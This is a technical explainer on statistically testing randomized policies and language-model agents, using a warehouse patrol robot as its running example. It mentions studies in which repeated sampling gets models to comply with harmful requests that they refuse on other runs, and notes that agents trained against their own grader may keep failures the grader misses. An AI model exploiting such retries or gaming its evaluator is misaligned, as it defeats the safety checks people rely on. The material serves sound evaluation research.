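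Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measured how often shields interfere. In a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a zero-threshold shield allowed just 2% of the choices of an agent that only maximized reward. In one of their drone delivery models, it allowed 98.7% of the choices of an agent trained to be cautious. These figures suggest that a designer should train the policy to be safe, so that the shield rarely has to intervene. They don't measure predictability directly, since a blocked choice may have several safe replacements.

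#### Shields for soft constraints

Raising the threshold leaves more choice, but the threshold applies to each action, not to the whole run. Suppose the robot passes 20 junctions a night and at each one takes an action with a 1% chance of ending in a missed checkpoint. Every action passes a 3% threshold, because the risk calculation assumes that the robot will act safely afterwards, but the robot misses a checkpoint on 18% of nights. Heck and colleagues found large failures of this kind in a model of power management. A shield that checked each action separately blocked none of the reward-seeking agent's choices, and the agent reached a bad state with 48% probability, although the limit was 1%.

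They also prove that when the limit on failure is above zero, no shield of this kind can guarantee it and still allow every policy that meets it. Suppose a robot is equally likely to enter either of two rooms, each room offers a safe action and one that always leads to failure, and the limit on failure is 50%. A policy that takes the bad action in only one room meets the limit, whichever room that is. A shield that allows both such policies must also allow one that takes the bad action in both rooms and fails every time, because in each room that policy acts just like one of the acceptable policies. When the limit is zero, a shield can guarantee it and allow every policy that meets it.

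Heck and colleagues respond with shields that guarantee the limit is met but rule out some acceptable policies. These shields use the history of the run and add permitted choices one at a time, checking after each addition that the worst policy they allow still meets the limit. In the slippery corridor, with a limit of 10%, such a shield allowed about 20% of the reward-seeking agent's choices, while the zero-threshold shield allowed 2%.

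Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the dilemma with a shield that gives the policy a budget of permitted risk and requires it to declare how it will divide that budget among the possible next states. In the example with two rooms, the policy would have to assign the whole budget to one room before the next room is determined. The shield also limits the probabilities of actions instead of only allowing or forbidding them. With 3% of risk left, a policy may take an action that leads to failure 30% of the time, as long as it chooses that action with a probability of at most 10% and otherwise takes no risk.

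#### When the model is uncertain

A shield's guarantee holds only if its model is right. Pranger and Könighofer consider building the model the main remaining obstacle to using shields, since their software automates most of the other steps. If the robot stops within half a meter in the model but slides farther on a wet floor, the shield may allow a move that ends in the forklift bay.

When the probabilities are unknown, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate a range for each one from samples and build a shield that is safe for every value in those ranges. In their experiments, the ranges together had 95% confidence, based on between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With few samples, the shield was overcautious, and sometimes the ranges were too wide to build one. Shields built from single best estimates earned good rewards but often failed the safety requirement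 when samples were scarce. The experiments checked safety on only 15 episodes per configuration, so the evidence that the method is safe comes mainly from its proof. Because the proof depends on the estimated ranges, its guarantee holds with only 95% confidence and is weaker than one based on known probabilities.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and updates the shield while the system is running. This creates a conflict between safety and exploration, because learning whether a currently forbidden action is safe may require trying it.

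### Building the policy from its specification

A designer can also start from the requirements and look for a policy that meets them. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) does this with reinforcement learning. Its algorithm puts more weight on safety whenever confidence that the policy meets its limit is too low. After training, it samples runs until confidence reaches a required level. The result therefore still depends on sampling. The policy is also deterministic, so it would be useless against burglars who learn routes.

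Control improvisation, the framework that combines hard, soft and randomness constraints, allows a proof instead. Fremont and Seshia show how to decide whether any policy can meet all three, and how to construct one if so. They rely on a quantity called width, which counts how many different runs a policy can keep possible whatever the opponent does. For a set X of sequences, it is

W(X) = max over σ of min over τ of |X ∩ Π(σ, τ)|,

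where Π(σ, τ) contains every sequence that can occur when the policy follows σ and the opponent follows τ. If a warehouse has 40 acceptable routes but burglars can block an aisle and leave only three, the width is at most three.

A policy that meets the specification exists exactly when

W(I) ≥ 1/ρ and W(A) ≥ (1 − ε)/ρ,

where I and A are, as before, the sequences that meet the hard constraint and those that also meet the soft one. It is easy to see why both conditions are necessary. If no sequence may have a probability above ρ, it takes at least 1/ρ of them to reach a total of 1. The sequences in A must have a total probability of at least 1 − ε, which takes at least (1 − ε)/ρ of them. Fremont and Seshia prove that the conditions are also sufficient by giving an algorithm that constructs the policy.

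The warehouse owner's limits, ε = 0.03 and ρ = 0.2, require W(I) ≥ 5 and W(A) ≥ 4.85. Widths are whole numbers, so the robot needs five routes that reach every checkpoint, and skipping checkpoints on purpose can't reduce that number. If the cap ρ were 0.01, the robot would need 100 permitted routes, of which three could skip a checkpoint.

#### Widths in the counter game

In Fremont and Seshia's counter game, each side moves twice. The counter must stay between −2 and 2 and should finish at zero or above.

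A width is computed backward from the end of the sequence. A finished sequence counts as 1 if it belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. Where the policy moves, the count is the sum of the counts of the next positions, because the policy can keep all of them possible by randomizing. Where the opponent moves, the count is the smallest count among the next positions.

For the hard constraint, the count before the opponent's last move is 1 if the counter is at −1, 0 or 1, and 0 if it is at −2 or 2, because the opponent could then push it out of range. Before the policy's second move, the count is 3 at 0, 2 at −1 or 1, and 1 at −2 or 2. The opponent moves just before this and picks the reachable position with the lowest count. That count is 2 if the policy's first move kept the counter at 0, and 1 if it added or subtracted. Summing over the policy's three possible first moves gives W(I) = 2 +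 1 + 1 = 4.

For the soft constraint, the policy can guarantee finishing at zero or above only if the counter is at 1 before the opponent's last move. It can guarantee that only by adding one at the start, and then in only one way, so W(A) = 1.

When ε and ρ are both 1/2, the conditions require widths of at least 2 and 1. The game meets both, with widths of 4 and 1. No policy can meet a ρ of 1/3, because the second condition would then require W(A) to be at least 1.5, and it is 1.

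The algorithm uses the same counts to choose its moves. It gives the sequence it counts in A a weight of 1/2 and each of the other three in I a weight of 1/6. Its first move is to add one with probability 1/2, leave the counter alone with probability 1/3, or subtract one with probability 1/6. If the opponent plays badly and leaves more sequences possible than the width guarantees, the algorithm ignores the extra ones. It must remember earlier moves to do this, and Fremont and Seshia give a game in which no policy without memory can succeed.

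#### The cost of computation

The computation needed to find the widths depends on how the designer writes the requirements. The designer can write them as a deterministic finite automaton, a diagram of states in which each symbol leads from each state to exactly one next state. A computer can then find the widths by filling in a table with one entry for each state at each point in the run. The time this takes grows polynomially with the size of the automaton and the length of the run. Fremont and Seshia used this method for their patrolling drone.

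Temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until", is often more convenient, but it makes the problem PSPACE-hard, and no known polynomial-time algorithm solves any PSPACE-hard problem. Fremont and Seshia's method needs only polynomial memory, but its running time can grow exponentially, and they doubt that it would be practical without further work. Translating the formulas into an automaton doesn't always help, since combining many simple requirements can make the automaton exponentially large. Even without the randomness constraint, finding a policy that satisfies such formulas against an opponent is PSPACE-hard.

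### Trading performance for randomness

Widths also show how much performance a designer must give up for more randomness. For a given cap ρ, and provided that W(I) is at least 1/ρ, the lowest achievable ε is 1 − ρW(A), or zero if that is negative. In the counter game, where W(A) is 1, every reduction in the cap has a price:

| Cap on any one sequence (ρ) | Lowest probability of missing the soft requirement (ε) |
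|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Below 1/4 | No policy exists |

When the environment is also random, its randomness alone can satisfy the cap, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use causal entropy instead to study the trade-off. They prove that the achievable combinations of performance and entropy form a convex set, so any weighted average of two achievable combinations is also achievable.

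When the surroundings involve chance but no opponent, they explore the limits of this set by maximizing the entropy plus λ times the probability of success. With λ = 0, the policy chooses evenly among all available actions. As λ grows, it favors the actions most likely to succeed, and they found that λ = 100 is nearly optimal for performance in practice. With an opponent, the policy also has to adjust λ during the run. If the opponent's move leaves more entropy available than the policy needs, the policy can raise λ to trade the surplus for a higher chance of success.

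In the simplest case, a policy chooses once between an action that succeeds and one that fails. If it always succeeds, it has no entropy. Reducing its success rate from 100% to 97% adds 0.19 bits, whereas reducing it from 53% to 50% adds only 0.003 bits. The first small reductions in performance therefore add the most randomness.

A designer can often avoid the sacrifice by adding acceptable behaviors. If the warehouse robot has 20 routes that each reach every checkpoint, and burglars can't block any of those routes, the robot can lower its cap from 0.2 to 0.05 and still plan to reach every checkpoint.

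## Setting up the test: configuration, seeds, scenarios and repeats

A test result applies only to the configuration that produced it. If someone updates the warehouse robot's map halfway through a 100-night test, the test covers two configurations, and the overall failure rate may be wrong for both. Testers therefore need to write down the configuration before the first run and keep it fixed until the last.

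### What to fix before the first run

An agent is a program that lets a language model act, for example by searching a database or issuing a refund. Many parts of an agent can change unnoticed. The language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, and higher temperatures give unlikely tokens a better chance.

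*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent by its prompt, tools, model (including the version and sampling settings) and the code that chooses the next step. Changing any of these creates a new policy, and the change may come from outside. Bhardwaj describes a customer support agent that sends 93% of tickets to the right team on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, because the provider updated the model without telling anyone.

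Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, adds the stopping rule, the state of the environment and the parser, which is the code that extracts a decision from the model's text. Testers should also log the settings the program sent, because these can differ from the intended ones. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the logs showed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the requests had left the temperature out, so the models ran at the provider's default. In addition, when the parser couldn't find a permitted decision in the text, it filled in the last option on the list, and the logs didn't mark these cases. A model that repeatedly gave unusable answers could therefore look perfectly consistent.

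For the patrol robot, the list would include the routes and their probabilities, the map, the detour rules, the software version and the battery charge at the start. The tester also has to restore the starting state before each run. If the robot nudges a pallet on one run and nobody puts it back, the next run takes place in a different scenario. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking, and reset the database before every attempt.

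Testers must also decide in advance how to judge a run, such as whether a checkpoint counts if the robot passes within a meter of it or arrives 15 minutes late. A tester who decides this after watching the runs can easily favor one verdict. A randomized policy has no single correct run, so the algorithm that separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones becomes safety critical itself, as Safe Autonomy points out. Li and colleagues mostly judge an attempt by the final state of the database, so an agent can pass with any sequence of steps that makes the right changes and no others.

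A rule that checks only the final decision can miss a required step that the agent skipped. One agent in Khatchadourian's experiments reached the same decision in all three trials in 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%. Given a record with a negative trade price, it quarantined the record every time but called the tool for alerting a human only once. If the agent is required to alert a human to such errors, the rule will still pass all three runs.

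### Where variation comes from

Repeated runs can differ because the policy makes random choices by design, the environment changes by chance, or the hardware rounds numbers differently. A tester should handle each cause differently.

Deliberate draws, such as the robot's choice of route, are part of the behavior being tested, so the robot should make them exactly as it will in use, with a fresh seed for each run. Setting a model's temperature to zero to get steadier results tests a different policy, one that always takes its most likely action.

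Randomness in the agent's environment is part of the scenario. The tester can fix it or draw it from a stated distribution, and the choice affects what the result means. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a second language model played the customer at a temperature of 0.3, so the customer's wording varied between attempts. An agent's success rate on a task therefore averages over both the customer's wording and the agent's own random draws. But the simulated customer was always cooperative and never changed its mind, so the results may not apply to customers who are uncooperative or change their minds.

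Rounding differences are an accident of how computers do arithmetic. The tester can remove them at some cost, or measure them and accept them.

### Why language models vary at temperature zero

A model at temperature zero should always give the same answer to the same prompt, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test of Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The researchers asked it 1,000 times at temperature zero to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the answers continued to diverge.

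The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the first addition loses the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in a total can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

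Thinking Machines found that answers to the same request vary mainly because the batch size, the number of requests a server handles together, varies. A busy server forms larger batches, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so one person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Many engineers had blamed the order in which parallel processors finish their work, but a graphics processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time.

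The researchers rewrote the relevant low-level programs to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The change slowed the model down. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved version.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared accuracy across 12 configurations and found that batch size, GPU count and GPU version could all change a model's answers at temperature zero. Models that reason at length before answering were especially sensitive, because a small early difference could lead to a different chain of reasoning.

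Rounding also matters above temperature zero, because it slightly changes the probabilities from which the model draws. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found significant changes for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible changes for those near 0 or 1. A designer who uses such a model to choose patrol routes should therefore keep each route's probability somewhat below its cap.

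Testers can't always choose the temperature. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some of the most advanced models don't accept a temperature setting. It also reports that a model running locally, with a fixed seed and one request at a time, repeats its output exactly, because the batch size never changes.

### Refusals that change between runs

Variation matters more when it affects whether a model refuses a dangerous request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labeled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label. When Larsen changed only the seed, the label changed for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature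 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

Some of these changes came from the judge. At temperature zero, one of the models gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but the judge, running at its default temperature of 1, labeled the identical replies inconsistently for nine of those requests. Testers can easily check for this by giving the judge the same reply several times.

The choice of categories had a larger effect. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with changing labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. More than half of the apparent instability therefore came from responses switching between refusal and partial compliance, which may not matter to whoever set the requirement.

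For one model, Larsen also found that a single reply matched the most common label out of five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. But the most common label is a poor standard for a safety requirement, because a model whose most common label for a request is "refuse" can still give a harmful answer to that request one time in five.

### Recording and replaying a run

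A tester who has logged the seed and every input can replay a failed simulation and pause the patrol robot at each junction to see where it went wrong.

A seed alone may not be enough. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions for an exact replay of an agent's run:

- The task, starting state, code and settings are the same.
- The agent's internal steps always give the same result from the same state and input.
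- The recording includes everything from outside that affects the run, such as model replies, tool results and the order of events.
- The software checks that it returns each recorded reply only to the request that originally produced it.

The language model doesn't need to be deterministic, because the replay uses its recorded replies instead of asking it again.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses recorded runs to test repairs. Its software can replay some steps from the recording while running others live with new code. In one example, a customer asks an agent to trade about $1,000 of stock, but the agent reads the amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The developer adds a limit to the trading tool and replays the run up to the sale. If the repair works, the tool now blocks it.

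Chawla and Koul replayed six recorded failures 20 times each and got identical results every time, although they used simple stand-ins for the language models. They also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools to see whether their tests would detect them. No test based on the six recordings could have detected 110 of these changes, because they did not change how the tools handled the recorded inputs. Each recording covers only one input. Any random call that the developer forgets to record will run live during the replay and may stop it from reproducing the original run.

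Replaying a run also doesn't test other seeds. If one seed in a thousand sends the robot through the forklift bay, replaying a different seed a million times won't reveal it. A developer who always tests with seed 42 has in effect tested a deterministic policy. The tester should therefore choose the seeds before seeing any results, generate them the same way the robot will in use, and count every run. If developers can replace seeds that fail, they need only about 20 attempts to get ten perfect runs from a robot that fails half the time.

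It also helps to use separate random number generators for the policy and its surroundings. If one generator determines both the route and the pallet positions, a software update that makes one extra draw while choosing a route will shift all the later draws. The same seed will then put the pallets in different places, and the tester won't be able to tell whether the update or the new layout changed the outcome.

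### More scenarios or more repeats

A tester with time for 1,000 runs can try 1,000 scenarios once each, or fewer scenarios several times each. Let fᵢ be the probability that the policy fails in scenario i. The tester draws m scenarios at random, runs each one k times with fresh seeds, and uses the overall share of failures as the estimated failure rate. The variance of this estimate is

σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mk).

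Here σ_b² is the variance of fᵢ between scenarios, so it is large when some scenarios are much harder than others. σ_w² is the average of fᵢ(1 − fᵢ), which measures how much the result varies when the tester repeats the same scenario. The share of failures in k runs of scenario i varies around fᵢ with variance fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)/k, which averages σ_w²/k across scenarios. Adding σ_b² for the variation in fᵢ itself, then dividing by m because the estimate averages m independent scenarios, gives the formula.

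Repeating scenarios reduces only the part of the variance that contains σ_w². For a fixed total number of runs, using a new scenario for every run therefore gives an estimate at least as precise as repeating scenarios does. But policies can differ in important ways that even a precise average doesn't show.

Suppose the warehouse owner is choosing between two policies that each miss a checkpoint on 1% of nights. The shortcut policy has a 1% chance each night of taking a route that skips a checkpoint, wherever the pallets are. The aisle 7 policy has a faulty detour rule, so it misses a checkpoint every time a pallet blocks aisle 7, which happens on 1% of nights, and never otherwise. For the shortcut policy, σ_b² is zero and σ_w² is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. For the aisle 7 policy, σ_b² is 0.0099 and σ_w² is zero.

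| | 1,000 scenarios, one run each | 100 scenarios, ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, shortcut policy | 0.31 percentage points | 0.31 percentage points |
| Standard error, aisle 7 policy | 0.31 percentage points | 0.99 percentage points |
| Chance of seeing no failures, shortcut policy | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Chance of seeing no failures, aisle 7 policy | 0.004% | 37% |

With one run per scenario, both policies will fail about ten times in 1,000 runs. The number of failures follows the same distribution for each policy, so testers can't use it to tell them apart. A tester might notice that a pallet blocked aisle 7 in all ten failures, but only if someone recorded the layout and thought to check it.

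Ten runs per scenario make the two policies easy to tell apart if the aisle 7 policy fails at all. It fails all ten runs in any scenario where the aisle is blocked, while the shortcut policy's failures are scattered, usually one to a scenario. But 100 scenarios have a 37% chance of not including a blocked aisle 7. A good compromise is to run 1,000 scenarios once each and then repeat the ones that failed. Repeating about ten scenarios nine more times adds only 90 runs. The aisle 7 policy will fail all of them, and the shortcut policy will probably fail one or none.

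The difference matters most when burglars can choose the scenario. If the robot uses the aisle 7 policy, they can raise its failure rate from 1% to 100% by leaving a pallet in aisle 7. Moving pallets doesn't help them against the shortcut policy, which misses a checkpoint 1% of the time wherever the pallets are.

Real systems can be closer to the aisle 7 policy. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five in about 80% of cases. Even unlimited repeats would therefore have narrowed the confidence interval for a model's score by 14% for the typical model and at most 23% for any model. The models ran at a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and repeats would probably help more at higher ones.

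A common mistake is to treat repeated runs of the same problem as independent. Zhou and colleagues analyzed 495 runs for each model and prompt, but these covered only 99 problems. They found that treating the runs as 495 separate problems made the interval for predicting performance on new problems about half as wide as it should have been.

They nevertheless recommend two or three runs per problem in a pilot test, because a single run can't reveal how much of the variance comes from the problems and how much from the model's draws. They also show how to choose the number of repeats when new scenarios are expensive. If a new scenario costs c_s and each run costs c_r, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from

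k = √[(σ_w²/σ_b²) × (c_s/c_r)].

In their data, five runs per problem would be best if writing a new problem cost about 88 times as much as running a model on it. Repeating each layout several times may also make sense in a warehouse where staff have to move pallets by forklift to set up a new one.

### Retries and pass^k

Small risks accumulate over repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is about 63%. Burglars who can try every night, or a user who can send a chatbot the same request repeatedly, will often get the failure they want.

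Whether retries help an attacker depends on where the randomness comes from. The shortcut policy makes a new draw each time, so 100 attempts in the same scenario have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. The aisle 7 policy does the same thing every time in the same scenario, so an attacker who picks one pallet layout at random and tries it 100 times has a 1% chance of seeing a failure.

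Larsen estimated how many attempts an attacker would need to get a model to comply. In about 13% of model-request pairs, the model complied fully at least once in 20 replies. For these pairs, the median expected number of attempts was two.

Retries can also hide failures. If a policy fails 10% of the time and the testing software quietly retries each failure up to twice, the reported failure rate will be 0.1%. Khatchadourian therefore recommends recording every attempt separately, including failures that are followed by a successful retry.

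*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) explains two measures researchers use for repeated attempts at a task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability θ, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ and pass^k is θᵏ. A programmer who can check several answers and keep the best one may care about pass@k, but a company that lets an agent handle refunds without supervision should care about pass^k.

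The measure pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer service tasks. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at its retail tasks, but only 25% of the time on all eight attempts. Newer agents still show a large gap. Li and colleagues gave each agent 20 attempts at each of their 507 tasks:

| Agent | Successful attempts | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed |
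|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra is far more consistent. It passed 231 tasks every time, while Kimi-K3 did so for only 68. But GPT-6 Astra also never passed 147 tasks, compared with 31 for Kimi-K3, and someone who needs one of those 147 will probably gain nothing by trying again.

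If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would pass all 20 attempts 0.03% of the time. It actually did so on 47.5% of tasks, because its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. This also means that a high pass^k doesn't show that a policy is safe against an opponent. If one scenario is drawn at random and repeated for 20 nights, the shortcut policy has an 82% chance of succeeding every night, compared with 99% for the aisle 7 policy. The aisle 7 policy scores higher even though burglars can make it fail whenever they like.

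Testers need to check how a published pass^k was calculated. Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 17.6% for Kimi-K3, although it passed only 13.4% of tasks all 20 times. Their formula raises the observed success rate on each task to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes counts as 36% of a full pass. They chose it because the stricter formula gives no credit for a task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak agents hard to compare.

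The number of attempts must also be the same for every system. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that chooses one label 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three attempts will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only 43%.

### Reducing noise with shared draws

Testers can often compare two policies more precisely, with the same number of runs, by giving both the same scenarios. Suppose an old version of the robot's software misses a checkpoint on 3% of nights and a new version on 2%. If the tester simulates 1,000 separate nights for each, the standard error of the difference is 0.70 percentage points, so a true improvement of one point could easily be missed. If the tester instead runs both versions on the same 1,000 nights, with the same pallets in the same places, and the new version fails only on nights when the old one also fails, the standard error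 falls to 0.31 points. Getting the same precision with separate nights would take almost five times as many runs.

The saving comes from the formula for the variance of a difference,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y),

where X and Y are the results of the two policies. Shared scenarios usually make the results rise and fall together, so the covariance is positive and the variance falls. The average difference stays the same.

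Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how far apart two models' scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must be for the difference to be statistically significant. When each model solves about half the problems, a comparison that ignores which problems each one solved needs a difference of 11 percentage points. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many repeated answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

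Repeats help much more in this comparison of two models than they did for Zhou and colleagues, who scored one model at a time. The difficulty of the problems causes most of the uncertainty in a single score, but two similar models tend to fail on the same problems, so much of this uncertainty cancels when they are compared. Most of what remains comes from the models' own random draws, which repeats can average out.

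Sharing the policies' own random draws is less reliable. Wang calls a fixed seed "brittle" because it only works with the exact same model. Once one version of the robot's software makes an extra draw, the two versions no longer use the same random number for the same choice. Sharing only the draws for pallets and burglars, and taking them from a separate generator, avoids this problem.

### Correcting for known probabilities

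Poker researchers developed another way to reduce noise. A program may win a hand through good play or lucky cards, and separating the two can take an enormous number of hands. *AIVAT* (2016) introduced a method that subtracts an estimate of the luck, using the known probabilities of the cards and of the program's own randomized actions.

After a random choice a, the corrected result is

result − [v(a) − Σ p(b) v(b)],

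where p(b) is the probability of each possible choice b, and v(b) is a prediction of the result after that choice. The expression in square brackets measures how much luckier the choice was than average. It averages zero over many draws even if the predictions are poor, so the correction doesn't bias the estimate. Better predictions remove more of the noise.

For example, suppose the owner wants to know the average length of a patrol. The robot chooses with equal probability among five routes that should take 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 minutes, and the actual time varies around these figures with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. If the robot draws the longest route and takes 61 minutes, the owner subtracts the 10 minutes by which that route's predicted time exceeds the average of 50, which gives a corrected time of 51 minutes. This correction reduces the variance from 54 to 4, so one night of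 corrected data gives about as precise an estimate as 13 or 14 nights of uncorrected data.

AIVAT applies this correction to every deal and every action by a player whose strategy is known. It also averages over other hands such a player could have held. In a real poker game, it reduced the standard deviation to a third, so researchers needed only about a tenth as many hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a similar reduction of 68% over a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em that a program played against itself. According to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), which develops the method further, the same ideas can apply outside games of this form.

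The correction reduces variance much less for rare failures. Suppose one of the robot's five routes misses a checkpoint on 11% of nights and the other four on 1%, for an average of 3%. Even with perfect predictions, correcting for the choice of route removes only about 5% of the variance, because most of it comes from chance events after the robot has chosen. The method also relies on the stated probabilities being correct. If a bug makes the robot choose the longest route more often than its stated probability, the corrected average will be wrong, while the plain average of the recorded times will still be right.

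## Deciding pass or fail from repeated runs

An acceptance test passes or fails a policy based on how many of its runs fail. Before the first run, the tester sets a limit on the failure rate and tolerable chances of false acceptance and false rejection. These choices determine the number of runs n and the maximum number of failures c allowed for a pass. The tester then completes all n runs and accepts the policy if it failed at most c times.

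### Allowing no failures

The simplest plan sets c to zero. If each run fails independently with probability p, the policy completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose p is the limit and the owner tolerates a probability α of false acceptance. A policy exactly at the limit passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and a worse policy passes less often, so the tester needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

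At 95% confidence, α is 0.05, and the rule requires 99 runs for a limit of 3%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, the number of runs is about 3/p, where p is the limit. Reducing the limit tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many runs, so sampling alone becomes impractical for very small limits.

This plan protects the owner but often fails good robots. A patrol robot that misses a checkpoint on 1% of nights, a third of the 3% limit, passes the 99-run test only about 37% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to miss a checkpoint on no more than about one night in 1,900.

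The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose a stray pallet stays in place for a week, and the robot misses a checkpoint every night until someone moves it. If this happens in 3% of weeks, the robot misses checkpoints on 3% of nights, but 99 consecutive nights cover only about 14 weeks, so the robot passes about 65% of the time instead of 5%. Simulating a fresh pallet layout for every run avoids this problem.

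Automated judges can undermine a test in a similar way. According to *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, proxy data, such as the verdicts of learned evaluators, can break the statistical assumptions behind a certificate, so a system may appear certified while still violating its safety constraints. This could happen, for example, if developers train an agent to satisfy the same judge that later grades it, because the agent's remaining failures would tend to be ones the judge fails to detect.

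### Allowing some failures

A plan that tolerates a few failures can treat good robots more fairly. If the true failure rate is p, the policy passes with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to c,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs fail.

Suppose the owner wants a robot that fails 3% of the time to pass the test with probability at most 5%, and one that fails 1% of the time to pass with probability at least 95%. For each number of allowed failures c, a computer can find the smallest number of runs n that meets the first condition and then check the second. The smallest plan that meets both has 521 runs and allows nine failures. The table compares it with two plans that have fewer runs but meet only the first condition.

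| True failure rate | 99 runs, no failures | 257 runs, up to 3 failures | 521 runs, up to 9 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% pass | 96% pass | over 99.9% pass |
| 1% | 37% | 74% | 96% |
| 1.5% | 22% | 46% | 74% |
| 2% | 14% | 24% | 40% |
| 3% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 4% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

All three plans protect the owner equally well against a robot at the limit. The extra runs mainly benefit the robot's developer, because plans with fewer runs reject many good robots.

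Nine failures in 521 runs is a rate of 1.7%, well below the limit of 3%. The gap allows for luck, because a robot with a true failure rate of 3% will sometimes fail less often than that during a test. The gap also means that a robot with a true rate of 2%, which meets the requirement, fails this test 60% of the time. Raising its chance of passing to 95% would take roughly 2,600 runs, because 2% and 3% are harder to tell apart than 1% and 3%.

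### Estimating the failure rate

The owner may also want to know the approximate failure rate, which statistical model checking estimates by simulating many runs of a model of the system. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) credits Younes and Simmons, and Hérault and colleagues, with the original papers. The method was developed because many realistic models have too many states for a computer to analyze exhaustively, whereas simulation follows only one run at a time.

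The result is a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true rate in, say, 95% of repetitions. Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its intervals reach that percentage for every possible true rate. Many common methods reach it only on average over all rates, and can fall far short of it for rates near zero, which matter most in safety tests.

The Wald interval, the usual textbook method, approximates the distribution of the number of failures with a bell curve. If p̂ is the share of k runs that failed, the 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/k). The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead. Its upper end is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing as few failures as were observed, and its lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing as many. The Okamoto interval is p̂ ± √(ln(2/δ)/(2k)), where δ is the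 permitted probability of error, here 0.05. Its width doesn't depend on how many runs failed.

Suppose a robot fails once in 100 runs:

| Method | 95% interval for the failure rate | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.95% to 2.95% | No |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.03% to 5.4% | Yes |
| Okamoto | 0% to 14.6% (cut off at zero) | Yes |

A tester who used the Wald interval would conclude that the robot meets the 3% limit. But a robot just over the limit has at most one failure in 100 runs about 19% of the time, so it would pass that often. The Wald interval is even worse when there are no failures, because it shrinks to the single value zero. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% completes 50 runs without a failure 61% of the time, and in all of those cases the "95%" interval excludes the true rate.

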